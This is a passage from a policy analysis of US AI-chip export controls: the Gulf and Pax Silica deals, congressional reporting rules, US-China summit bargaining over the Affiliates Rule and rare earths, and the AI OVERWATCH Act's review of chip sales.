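In 2026 Washington began to combine the two kinds of bargain in Pax Silica, a State Department initiative for countries that supply or use AI technology. The Netherlands joined in June. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) calls this important because of ASML and reports continuing tension over the MATCH Act, the pending bill on chipmaking equipment. The UAE is also a member, and its foreign ministry's *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* describes the country as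 among the first in the Gulf to join.

In November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration in San Francisco. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared effort, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

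Signing the Pax Silica declaration does not entitle a country to chips. The UAE's arrangement remains the clearest case of access in return for closer alignment on export controls. The State Department linked the two in March, and BIS cited the UAE's controls when it dropped the license requirement in July. Pax Silica could become a way to offer other countries similar terms, but for now a member that tightens its controls has no guarantee that BIS will reward it.

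### What the executive must tell Congress

Congress has required presidents to disclose their international agreements since 1972, after senators discovered secret military commitments in Asia and elsewhere. The Case-Zablocki Act of that year required the State Department to send Congress the text of every binding agreement within 60 days after it took effect, but did not give Congress the power to reject an agreement.

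The Act did not cover non-binding arrangements, which left a large gap in reporting as presidents used them more. Researchers who sued under the Freedom of Information Act also found many binding agreements that the government had reported late or never published, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*.

Congress rewrote the law on reporting international agreements in December 2022, in section 5947 of that year's defense bill. A Senate committee report printed in the Congressional Record (2022) called the old Act "highly-limited and long-outdated". Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send new binding agreements and certain non-binding ones to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees each month, with an explanation of the legal authority for each agreement. The department must also publish the texts, usually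 within about four months, except for material such as classified information.

A non-binding arrangement qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing. The law excludes arrangements made under defense or intelligence authorities.

The UAE framework seems to meet this test easily. The State Department has publicly reaffirmed it, and BIS gave it as a reason for changing the law exporters must follow. The government has to report the framework anyway if it regards it as binding. The Saudi memorandum probably qualifies for similar reasons. The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan probably does not, because the three governments reached it eight months before the new requirements took effect.

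Neither the State Department nor the committees appear to have said publicly whether Congress received the Gulf texts. That does not prove a violation, since the department may have sent them confidentially. A senior Democrat on either committee could remove any doubt about whether the law applies by requesting the texts in writing, which requires no Republican votes.

Even full compliance with the Act might not give Congress the quantities and security conditions, because these may be in the licenses rather than in the agreement. The Act does not cover licenses, so Congress would have to get that information from Commerce, as Brian Mast did with the data on chip sales to China.

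### How long such agreements last

Legal scholars have long debated whether executive agreements are as reliable as treaties. In *Treaties' End* (2008), Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School counted roughly 2,700 executive agreements backed by Congress and fewer than 400 treaties that the United States made between 1980 and 2000. Hathaway argued that agreements backed by both houses can be more dependable than treaties, partly because a president can leave a treaty more easily than undo a statute. Her counts don't measure how long the agreements lasted, though.

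Julian Nyarko measured that in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019). He took several thousand agreements from the State Department's published lists of those in force, covering the early 1980s to 2012. He then used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an agreement will end in a given year and can include agreements that were still in force when the data stopped.

Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after he adjusted for other observable characteristics. He suggested that a president who makes the effort to win two-thirds of the Senate shows other countries that he is serious. But the treaty form may not be the cause, because presidents may choose treaties for promises they already expect to keep.

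Neither study included non-binding arrangements, so neither gives an estimate for chip deals. Nyarko's explanation suggests that such deals would be fragile, because announcing a framework during a state visit takes a president little effort. But the Dutch and Japanese controls have lasted more than three years, through a change of president in Washington and changes of government in both countries, because they were in Dutch and Japanese law and perhaps because of American pressure. The AI Diffusion Rule was a binding regulation, but BIS stopped enforcing it after four months. How long a chip deal lasts probably depends less on whether the original text was binding than on whether each government has written it into its own rules and still benefits from it.

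### Was it necessary to negotiate?

Defenders of these agreements usually argue that the United States cannot control the supply of technology alone, which is largely right for chipmaking equipment. BIS can claim authority over a Dutch machine that depends on American technology, but it needs Dutch cooperation to inspect, investigate and prosecute. ASML could also try to replace its American parts if Washington pressed too hard. But negotiation was slow, and Chinese factories had almost a year between the American and Dutch controls to stockpile equipment.

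The defense is weaker in the Gulf, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy advanced AI chips but do not make them. Its supporters have to argue that the UAE would otherwise have turned to China. In 2025 Huawei offered Emirati customers a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China, according to The Star. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, saw that as a reason to move faster, but some of his colleagues thought such a small offer showed how little Huawei could spare. The colleagues had the stronger argument in 2025, and Washington could have asked for more or promised less.

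It could also have imposed safeguards without a deal. BIS can attach security conditions to any license, and the Diffusion Rule set standards for approved data centers in a public regulation. The best argument for the UAE arrangement is that a government-to-government agreement adds the help of the other country's customs officers and police, which no license condition on G42 can provide. BIS says it works closely with the Emirati authorities and regards the UAE as a regional leader in trade controls, but it said so while defending its own rule.

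John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before the deal was complete, according to Fortune (2025). The administration may have obtained guardrails, but it has not given anyone outside the government a way to verify them. The public learned of the planned volume from unnamed officials and of the first delivery from the buyer's ambassador. The July rule is a partial exception because it names the approved companies and sets a date for two of them, but it also removed the licenses that might have shown how many chips those companies were getting.

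The law lets a president reverse such access easily, which critics also complain about, but doing so would be difficult in practice. American companies are investing billions of dollars in the Abu Dhabi campus, and the Pentagon wants Emirati help against Iran. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the region was "pretty solid and institutional" and rested on agreements between governments, so even Jensen Huang's departure would not change its direction. Emirati officials may worry that the next president will cancel the arrangement, but Americans who distrust G42 have more reason to worry that the next president will have too much to lose by cancelling it, after most of the chips have arrived.

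## Bargaining over controls between the US and Chinese leaders

The Gulf states could offer money for American chips. China can also threaten to restrict its exports of rare earths. It refines about 90% of the rare earths used in magnets, according to the International Energy Agency, and those magnets go into car motors, drones and missiles. When the US and Chinese presidents meet, they can bargain over chip controls along with minerals, tariffs and soybeans.

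US and Chinese leaders usually bargain over export controls in stages. One government links a control to something it wants from the other. The leaders then approve an outline, often one that their trade officials settled a few days earlier, and the two governments often describe it differently. Afterward, the US Bureau of Industry and Security suspends a rule, delays a new one or grants licenses, and China's Ministry of Commerce makes similar changes to its own controls. Only this last stage affects exporters.

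### The ZTE settlement

The precedent is the 2018 case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment that depended on American parts, including Qualcomm's chips. In March 2017 ZTE admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. BIS also imposed a seven-year ban on supplying the company, but suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then falsely told the government that it had disciplined 35 employees. In April 2018 BIS put the ban into force, and within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

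Xi raised the ZTE case with Trump by telephone. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, wrote in *The Room Where It Happened* (2020) that Xi offered to owe Trump a favor, and that Trump replied he was acting because of Xi. Bolton had fallen out with Trump by the time the book appeared, but Trump's public account was similar. On May 13 Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote. The next day he connected the decision to the trade deal he was negotiating, while his commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, described ZTE as an enforcement matter separate from trade.

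Under the new settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if the company broke the terms. ZTE had to replace its board and senior managers and pay for a compliance team chosen by BIS. The settlement also included a new ten-year ban, which was suspended. BIS lifted the old ban on July 13.

A group of senators led by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, tried to restore the ban by adding it to the annual defense bill, which the Senate passed 85–10 on June 18. Trump lobbied Republicans against the provision, and the negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills dropped it in July. They kept a narrower measure that stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE and its larger rival Huawei. The same bill contained ECRA, which gave the president permanent power over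 exports.

The 85 votes were for the whole defense bill, so they are weak evidence of how many senators would have fought for the ZTE provision. A president who finishes a deal quickly also has an advantage over any legislature. By the time the negotiators decided on the provision, ZTE had paid and BIS had lifted the ban, so Congress would have had to break a signed settlement.

The settlement was a severe punishment, but as a trade concession it gained the United States very little. Trump's first large tariffs on Chinese goods took effect on July 6, a week before BIS lifted the ban, and China retaliated the same day. American officials had wanted China to approve Qualcomm's $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, but Chinese regulators never did, and Qualcomm abandoned the deal later in July.

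### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce

In 2025, the US and Chinese leaders bargained over a general rule, the Affiliates Rule. BIS published it on September 30 to stop companies on US trade restriction lists from buying through subsidiaries. The rule added together the stakes of different listed owners, so if two listed companies each held 25% of a third, exporters had to treat the third as listed too.

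On October 9, weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet, China announced export controls on rare earths that reached well beyond its borders. A factory in another country would have needed a Chinese license to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as BIS claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Chinese officials listed the Affiliates Rule among their grievances. On October 10, Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff and new controls on "critical software".

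Officials worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and the leaders approved it in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10 and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. China would suspend its October controls, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans in each of the next three years.

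On export controls, each government mainly gave up a measure that was a few weeks old. The exchange returned them roughly to where they had been in early September, apart from the tariff cut and the soybean purchases.

The White House also announced "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023" on critical minerals, which was an exaggeration. China suspended a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still banned sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. It also kept the rare earth controls it introduced in April 2025 in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, which were still tightly restricting some exports in May 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

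Before meeting Xi in Busan, Trump said he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with him. Afterward he told reporters that they had talked about chips but not Blackwell. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers had persuaded him not to raise Blackwell. Trump announced the H200 decision in December, outside any summit, though he wrote that he had informed Xi.

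### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in extra farm purchases, and a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that presumably excludes advanced chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the summit, but neither government announced anything about the company's H200 chip. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, confirmed that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls.

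China's account was less detailed than the White House's. Its Ministry of Commerce confirmed an expansion of farm trade but not the $17 billion. The White House said China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium and other minerals, but S&P Global (2026) found no mention of this in Beijing's follow-up statements. Asked about it on May 20, the ministry replied that it was reviewing license applications that met its rules and was willing to work with the United States. The promise to address concerns has no quantities or dates, so it is hard to break or enforce.

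The leaders did not extend the truce in Beijing, but they had to deal with the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the tariffs they had bargained over in Busan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected China to accept the old rates under a different statute "as long as they don't go higher", and the Chinese ministry asked only that tariffs not exceed the level agreed in Busan. China could have demanded new concessions from Trump in return for accepting tariffs that the court had already removed, but it seems to have preferred to avoid disturbing the truce.

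In Washington in September, Bessent announced the extension of the trade truce to January 10 before the leaders met. He had been discussing with Vice Premier He Lifeng whether they "could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), but Bessent did not commit to finishing one by the new deadline. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the extension, an arrangement for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, a dialogue on AI risks and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but it does not include chips. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, reported that major differences over trade and AI remained.

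Chuck Schumer said during that visit that Trump was "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call. The accusation fits 2025, when BIS lifted its restrictions on chip-design software and then suspended the Affiliates Rule in bargains with China. No public evidence shows that Trump gave up any chip control in Beijing or Washington in 2026 beyond extending that suspension.

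### When the suspension ran out

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on November 9, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to January 10, 2027. BIS did not ask for comments on the extension, and it left the comments that companies had already sent on the original rule for "future, subsequent rulemakings". More than a year after BIS wrote the rule, exporters still did not know whether they would have to check their customers' shareholders.

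China extended its suspensions one at a time. On November 9 its Ministry of Commerce announced two more months of relief for 16 American organizations on its export control list and attributed this to the latest round of talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Suppliers still have to apply for a license to sell to them. Two weeks later the ministry extended the relief on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). This date is 17 days after the American suspension ends.

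These suspensions end automatically unless an official renews them, so both governments can maintain a threat without taking any action. If BIS had repealed the Affiliates Rule in 2025 instead of suspending it, it would have had to issue a new rule to restore the threat.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump said they had discussed AI, trade and oil shipments. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship and that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety. It does not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. BIS's rule on remote access took effect the day they met. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as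 trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Any further extension of the truce would probably wait for the leaders' next meeting, in Miami in December, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Announced by one side, or only discussed | Effect on US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule and of China's October rare earth controls | Removal in practice of China's older mineral controls (White House) | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule |
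| Beijing, May 2026 | Board of Trade; more farm trade | $17 billion a year in farm purchases; action on rare earth shortages (White House) | None announced |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two-month extension of the truce | A "bigger deal" (Bessent) | Longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule, by a BIS rule in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new trade terms | Action plan (China); talks on AI, trade and oil (Trump) | None announced; the remote access rule took effect that day |

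### Two-level games and tied hands

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of bargaining between national leaders in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader negotiates at two levels at once, with the foreign government and with the people at home whose approval the deal needs. Putnam called the deals that could win approval at home the leader's "win-set". Two leaders can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

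A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens a leader's bargaining position. If Xi knows that Trump can get almost any deal approved, he can hold out for the one he likes best. A leader with a small win-set can refuse a demand by pointing to opposition at home, though he may end up with no deal.

Trump's win-set on chips is legally very large. He did not need a vote in Congress to suspend the Affiliates Rule or to license the H200. In practice, Xi does not need a legislature's approval either, but he has committed China to making its own chips, which limits how many American chips he can accept.

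Putnam also distinguished a leader who chooses to break his word from one who cannot get his promise approved at home, and he called the second case "involuntary defection". If Trump promised Xi Blackwell chips and Congress then banned the sale, Trump's defection would be involuntary. Xi might therefore offer less for a promise that Congress could soon cancel. A ban passed before the talks would at least make clear to both leaders that Trump could not offer the chips.

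The economist Thomas Schelling made the point about tied hands earlier, arguing in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is close to the chip dispute. If American negotiators are free to accept whatever they can get, their foreign counterparts may expect them to give way, but the negotiators can hold their position if a statute limits what they can accept and Congress clearly won't change it in time.

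A constraint from Congress helps the president bargain only if the Chinese side sees it and believes in it. Pending bills probably don't meet that condition. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that the Chinese regard such "noises" from Washington as a natural part of the relationship. An enacted ban would be harder to dismiss, unless the president could waive it, because Xi could then ask for the waiver.

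Bessent opposed the chip legislation days before the Shenzhen meeting, although a negotiator might be expected to welcome a law he could cite as a reason to refuse concessions. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced." This addresses the concern that the rules are too weak, but not the concern that he and Trump will trade them away, an option he may want to keep.

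Tying hands can also go wrong when both sides do it. If Congress forbids loosening chip controls and Xi publicly refuses to release rare earths unless the controls are loosened, neither leader can back down easily.

### A worked example

Suppose China will supply rare earths in return for one of three packages. The numbers are invented and show how much each country gains compared with no deal, after subtracting any damage to its security.

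| What the United States gives | US gain | Chinese gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts | 6 | 2 |
| Tariff cuts and older chips | 4 | 5 |
| Tariff cuts and Blackwell chips | 1 | 8 |

In this example, Xi is in the stronger position and can insist on the package he likes best, as long as the United States still gains something. Without a ban, he asks for Blackwell chips, and the United States gains 1. If Congress has banned Blackwell sales, he asks for older chips instead, and the United States gains 4. If Congress has banned all chip concessions, he must accept tariff cuts, and the United States gains 6. A stricter law therefore gives the United States a better result in this case.

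Now suppose refusing a deal is worth 3 to China, perhaps because its own chips are improving or because it can threaten to restrict rare earth exports later. Tariff cuts alone are worth only 2 to it, so it refuses if Congress has banned all chip concessions.

| Law | US gain if refusing is worth 0 to China | US gain if refusing is worth 3 to China |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1 | 1 |
| Ban on Blackwell sales | 4 | 4 |
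| Ban on all chip concessions | 6 | 0, because there is no deal |

The broad ban could produce either the best or the worst result in the table, depending on how much China wants a deal, which Congress can only guess. The narrow ban is safer because it leaves the president something to offer China.

The result also depends on how strong the president's bargaining position is. If Trump could dictate the terms in the first case, he would offer only tariff cuts, and no law would improve on that. Under a formula by the mathematician John Nash, leaders of equal strength would choose the package with the largest product of their two gains. The products are 12, 20 and 8, so the leaders would agree on tariff cuts and older chips. A ban on Blackwell would then change nothing, while a broad ban would raise the American gain from 4 to 6.

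So far the example assumes that the president wants what is best for the country. Suppose instead that the Blackwell package would leave the United States worse off by 2, but Trump values it at 3 because he wants farmers' votes and a successful summit. He would accept it. A ban would then help even if it left the two countries with no deal. Warren and Schumer worry mostly about this possibility, that Trump will give up security for the wrong things, and less that he will bargain badly.

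Banning a chip gives the president little leverage if China does not much want it. Beijing held back imports of the H200 after Washington approved them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component China needs to make its own AI chips. If that is still Beijing's priority, a law about memory or chipmaking equipment would affect the bargaining more than one about Blackwell chips.

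### Security traded for short-term gains

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the best test of this worry. It did little to weaken controls on AI chips, because exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, though many were confused about this until May 2026. It probably did more to weaken controls on chipmaking equipment and other goods that a listed company could buy through a subsidiary.

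By November 2026, China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised but had bought only a fraction of the other farm products, according to AsiaOne. Rare earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. China also had not released two Americans whom the US government considers wrongfully detained.

There was reason to expect this, because China had not met the purchase commitments it made to Trump in January 2020, as the Lowy Institute pointed out after the Beijing summit. Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought 57% of what it had promised for 2020 and 2021.

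China can also delay keeping its promises more easily than the United States can. Once BIS suspends a rule, every exporter can rely on the suspension until a published date, whereas China releases rare earths one license at a time and can slow down without announcing it. Shen said China had learned to keep its promises "step by step", holding some back in case Washington became tougher.

The United States could do the same, and the two-month extension in September was a move in that direction. It is a better bargain than another full year because any further extension will need Trump's approval in January. It is considerably worse for companies that must plan around the Affiliates Rule.

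### Controls held back, and controls decided too quickly

A government that wants a good summit has a reason to postpone new controls. BIS reportedly postponed new controls during the 2025 talks. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that, to preserve the truce, the administration had dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone companies and would not adopt major new export controls.

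The timing of the remote access rule is evidence against the strongest version of this charge. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that BIS released the rule in the week of Trump's trip to Shenzhen and that officials prepared for a Chinese response. But the Nvidia scandal had just made delay embarrassing, and the administration was divided over chip sales, according to the same report. The rule shows that a president can tighten controls during a truce when there is enough pressure at home. How many other rules officials shelved is unknown, because shelved rules aren't published.

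The opposite danger is that a president decides too quickly. Ordinary licensing gives specialists in several departments a chance to object. Trump announced ZTE's rescue in May 2018, before the Commerce Department had negotiated any terms. Commerce then obtained strict terms, but ZTE already knew during the talks that the president wanted it back in business.

The later cases are more reassuring. If the Journal's account is right, Trump's advisers stopped the Blackwell idea before he reached Busan. In Beijing, the negotiators seem to have kept chip controls off the agenda. Both outcomes depended on the president's willingness to listen, because no law required him to consult anyone before making Xi an offer.

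### New leverage

If China can get an American control lifted by restricting its own exports, it has a reason to invent more restrictions. The events of October 2025 fit this worry well. China announced sweeping rare earth controls nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule. Most of those controls had not yet taken effect when China traded them for the suspension of the rule, which was already in force.

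Trump did something similar with the 100% tariff and the software controls he threatened that month, so the incentive works in both directions.

China also imposed export controls when the United States refused to bargain. It began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium exports in 2023, when the Biden administration was declining to negotiate over security controls. It announced the near-total ban on selling them to the United States on December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. Chinese officials evidently saw a use for these controls even when the United States would not make concessions to have them lifted. The later deals probably encouraged them to go further, but China would have had some leverage without those deals.

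Congress could provoke the same reaction, since Beijing has promised to retaliate against the chip bills. A president could not suspend a statute to settle that dispute, so he would have to offer something else, such as lower tariffs, or ask Congress to change the law.

### The case for flexibility

Defenders of Trump's bargaining can reply that he had few alternatives in 2025. China's April controls quickly caused shortages, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough magnets. The Pentagon agreed in July to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, but the company's large new magnet factory was not due to open until 2028. A president who could not relax any export control would have faced years of shortages and had only tariffs to bargain with, many of which the Supreme Court later struck down.

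This is a good argument for suspending the Affiliates Rule. Car factories and weapons makers needed magnets within weeks, and BIS could restore the rule later. The argument is weaker as a defense of the whole approach, because China imposed the April controls in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. Trump could have offered to cut the tariffs first, and a tariff cut was part of what the US gave China at Busan.

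The argument also gives little support to selling China the best chips. China released some rare earths in 2025 without receiving any Blackwell chips, so a ban on Blackwell sales would not have prevented either of that year's bargains over export controls, though a law that froze every control would have blocked both. American dependence on Chinese rare earths is a reason for Congress to fix only some controls in law and leave the president free to suspend others, such as the rule on affiliates, at least until American companies can get their magnets elsewhere.

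## Congressional review of individual chip sales

Congress can also leave licensing to BIS but require notice of each chip sale and time to object. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, takes this approach. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales in much the same way since 1976.

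The bill changed considerably over the next year. The final defense bill temporarily bans the strongest chips and keeps some form of review for weaker ones, but probably drops the vote to block a sale. This change may matter less than it seems, because Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a vote.

### The chips and countries covered

Mast's original bill applied to data center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance relative to their area. It also covered chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H20 falls below the processing limits, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it would still need a license.

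The countries were China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Like the 2023 BIS requirement, the bill covered sales to those countries' companies wherever they were located. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that a Malaysian company owns. The final defense bill deals with remote access separately, according to *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

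Jim Banks's Senate version of April 2026 no longer named Venezuela, but it let the secretary of state add other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. It also defined "restricted" chips as those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same limit that BIS used in January 2026 to separate the H200 from the B200. FDD Action identified these chips with Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the limit is only a TPP of 4,800. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just below 21,000, as it designed the H20 to fit earlier limits. Oddly, it would also restrict a new chip with a TPP of 10,000, while BIS could still license the more powerful H200.

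### What BIS would have to tell Congress

BIS would have to send each license application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would see the number of chips, the buyer and the license conditions. The requirement would apply to a sale of any size, even a single server, and BIS could not avoid it by issuing one general license for many sales.

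BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American buyers or erode the American lead in installed computing power. The hardest certification would be that BIS has enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. An official who read this requirement literally could hardly license a sale to Tencent or Alibaba, because both are on the Pentagon's list, so the requirement might stop more sales than a vote in Congress would.

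The certification requirement would be difficult to enforce. Mast and Banks both placed the new section inside ECRA, which exempts export control decisions from ordinary court review. A judge might stop BIS from issuing a license without a certification, but would be unlikely to reject a certification for being unconvincing.

The version that entered the Senate defense bill in July 2026 seems easier to satisfy. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Commerce would certify that a sale would not undermine U.S. supply, divert foundry capacity, violate existing controls on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. Certifying compliance with existing controls is a much weaker commitment than promising that the buyer will never help the Chinese military.

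### Trusted companies and the end of the bans

The bill's exemption for trusted buyers would not apply to sales to China. It would let approved American companies send chips to most other countries without a license, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips in use. A company would have to meet security standards and undergo an annual audit or attest that it complied. It could install at most half of its computing power abroad, so a company with 100,000 H200s could put no more than 50,000 outside the United States. Entities from the listed countries could own no more than 10% of the company.

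In June 2026, Mast offered a revised version of his bill as an amendment to the House defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Neither version lets the president waive the requirements, and both would cancel existing licenses for the covered sales.

Both would also stop BIS from licensing any covered chip, including the H200, until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. Mast set no deadline for the strategy, so the ban could end within weeks or last for years, depending on when the administration submitted it.

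The June text contained a separate ban on restricted chips, with no end date. But two years after submitting the strategy, BIS could change the definition of a restricted chip if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and the change did not harm national security. In July, Senate negotiators shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office.

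The Business Times describes the final measure as blocking Blackwell-class sales for "at least" 18 months. That wording would fit the June design, in which BIS gains the power to loosen the ban but need not use it. If Congress wrote a simple expiration date instead, BIS could license Blackwell sales as soon as the ban expired, presumably after giving the same notice as for older chips.

If the 18-month ban begins when the bill becomes law in December 2026, it will end in June 2028, about seven months before President Trump leaves office. A two-year ban starting then would have left him only a few weeks to approve sales.

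### Whether the vote survived

In the original bill, Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days of the notice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, after BIS had issued its H200 rule. The approved version would write some of that rule's security requirements into law, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). FDD Action's January 21 statement still described a 30-day review and a joint resolution.

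| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Defense bill, July to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Same treatment as other covered chips | Banned | Banned | Banned for at least 18 months |
| Notice before other sales | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Certification to Congress; period not reported |
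| Vote to block a sale | Joint resolution, with a fast track | None | Joint resolution, without a fast track | None reported |

The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, keeps some congressional review. 中财网 reported that the act gives Congress more power to review advanced chip exports, but its report did not mention a vote. Banks left the vote out of his April bill, and his office's July summary does not mention one. Congress therefore seems to have kept notice and certification but dropped the special procedure for blocking a sale.

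Congress can still pass a law against a particular sale, because it does not need an earlier law to authorize this. It probably lost the fast track in Mast's original bill, which was based on the procedure for reviewing arms sales. Under that procedure, senators can bring a resolution to the floor if a committee has not acted on it after ten days, and debate is limited to ten hours. Opponents therefore cannot filibuster by prolonging debate until 60 senators vote to end it. The House fast track was weaker because it began only after a committee had reported the resolution.

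In January 2019, the 60-vote requirement stopped a Senate resolution to keep sanctions on Rusal, a Russian aluminum company. The Treasury Department had notified Congress that it would lift the sanctions. The House voted 362–53 to keep them, but only 57 senators voted to advance a similar resolution, three short of the number needed to end debate. Treasury then lifted the sanctions, and the president never had to veto a resolution.

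### Why Congress cannot block a sale alone

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, majorities in both houses of Congress could stop a sale without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ended such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the United States, and the House then voted to overturn that decision under a law that let either house do so.

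The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had exercised legislative power because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, both houses must pass such a measure and present it to the president, who can veto it. Congress may still require an agency to report a decision and wait before carrying it out.

Justice Byron White objected that the ruling forced Congress to choose between withholding power from the executive and trying to write hopelessly detailed laws, or delegating the power and losing control over how the executive used it. The dispute over chips is largely about the same choice.

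Congress changed the arms sale law in 1986 so that blocking a sale requires a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any other bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI Overwatch Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* states that Congress could block a chip export this way. But a president who wants the sale will presumably veto the resolution.

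Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if every member votes. Either 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore block an override and preserve a sale, even if every other member of Congress opposes it.

Congress would also be short of time. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to veto a resolution. If he uses them all, both houses would have to pass the resolution within about 18 days of the notice to leave a day for an override vote. Congress could still pass a law against the sale after the 30 days, but by then BIS might have issued the license and Nvidia might have shipped the chips.

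To allow for the summer recess, Mast's June text would have made BIS wait 60 days instead of 30 after notices sent between July 10 and September 7. But it kept the 30-day deadline for the joint resolution, so members would have had no extra time to block a sale.

### The record of arms sale review

Since *Chadha*, Congress has passed four resolutions disapproving arms sales. Presidents vetoed all four, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

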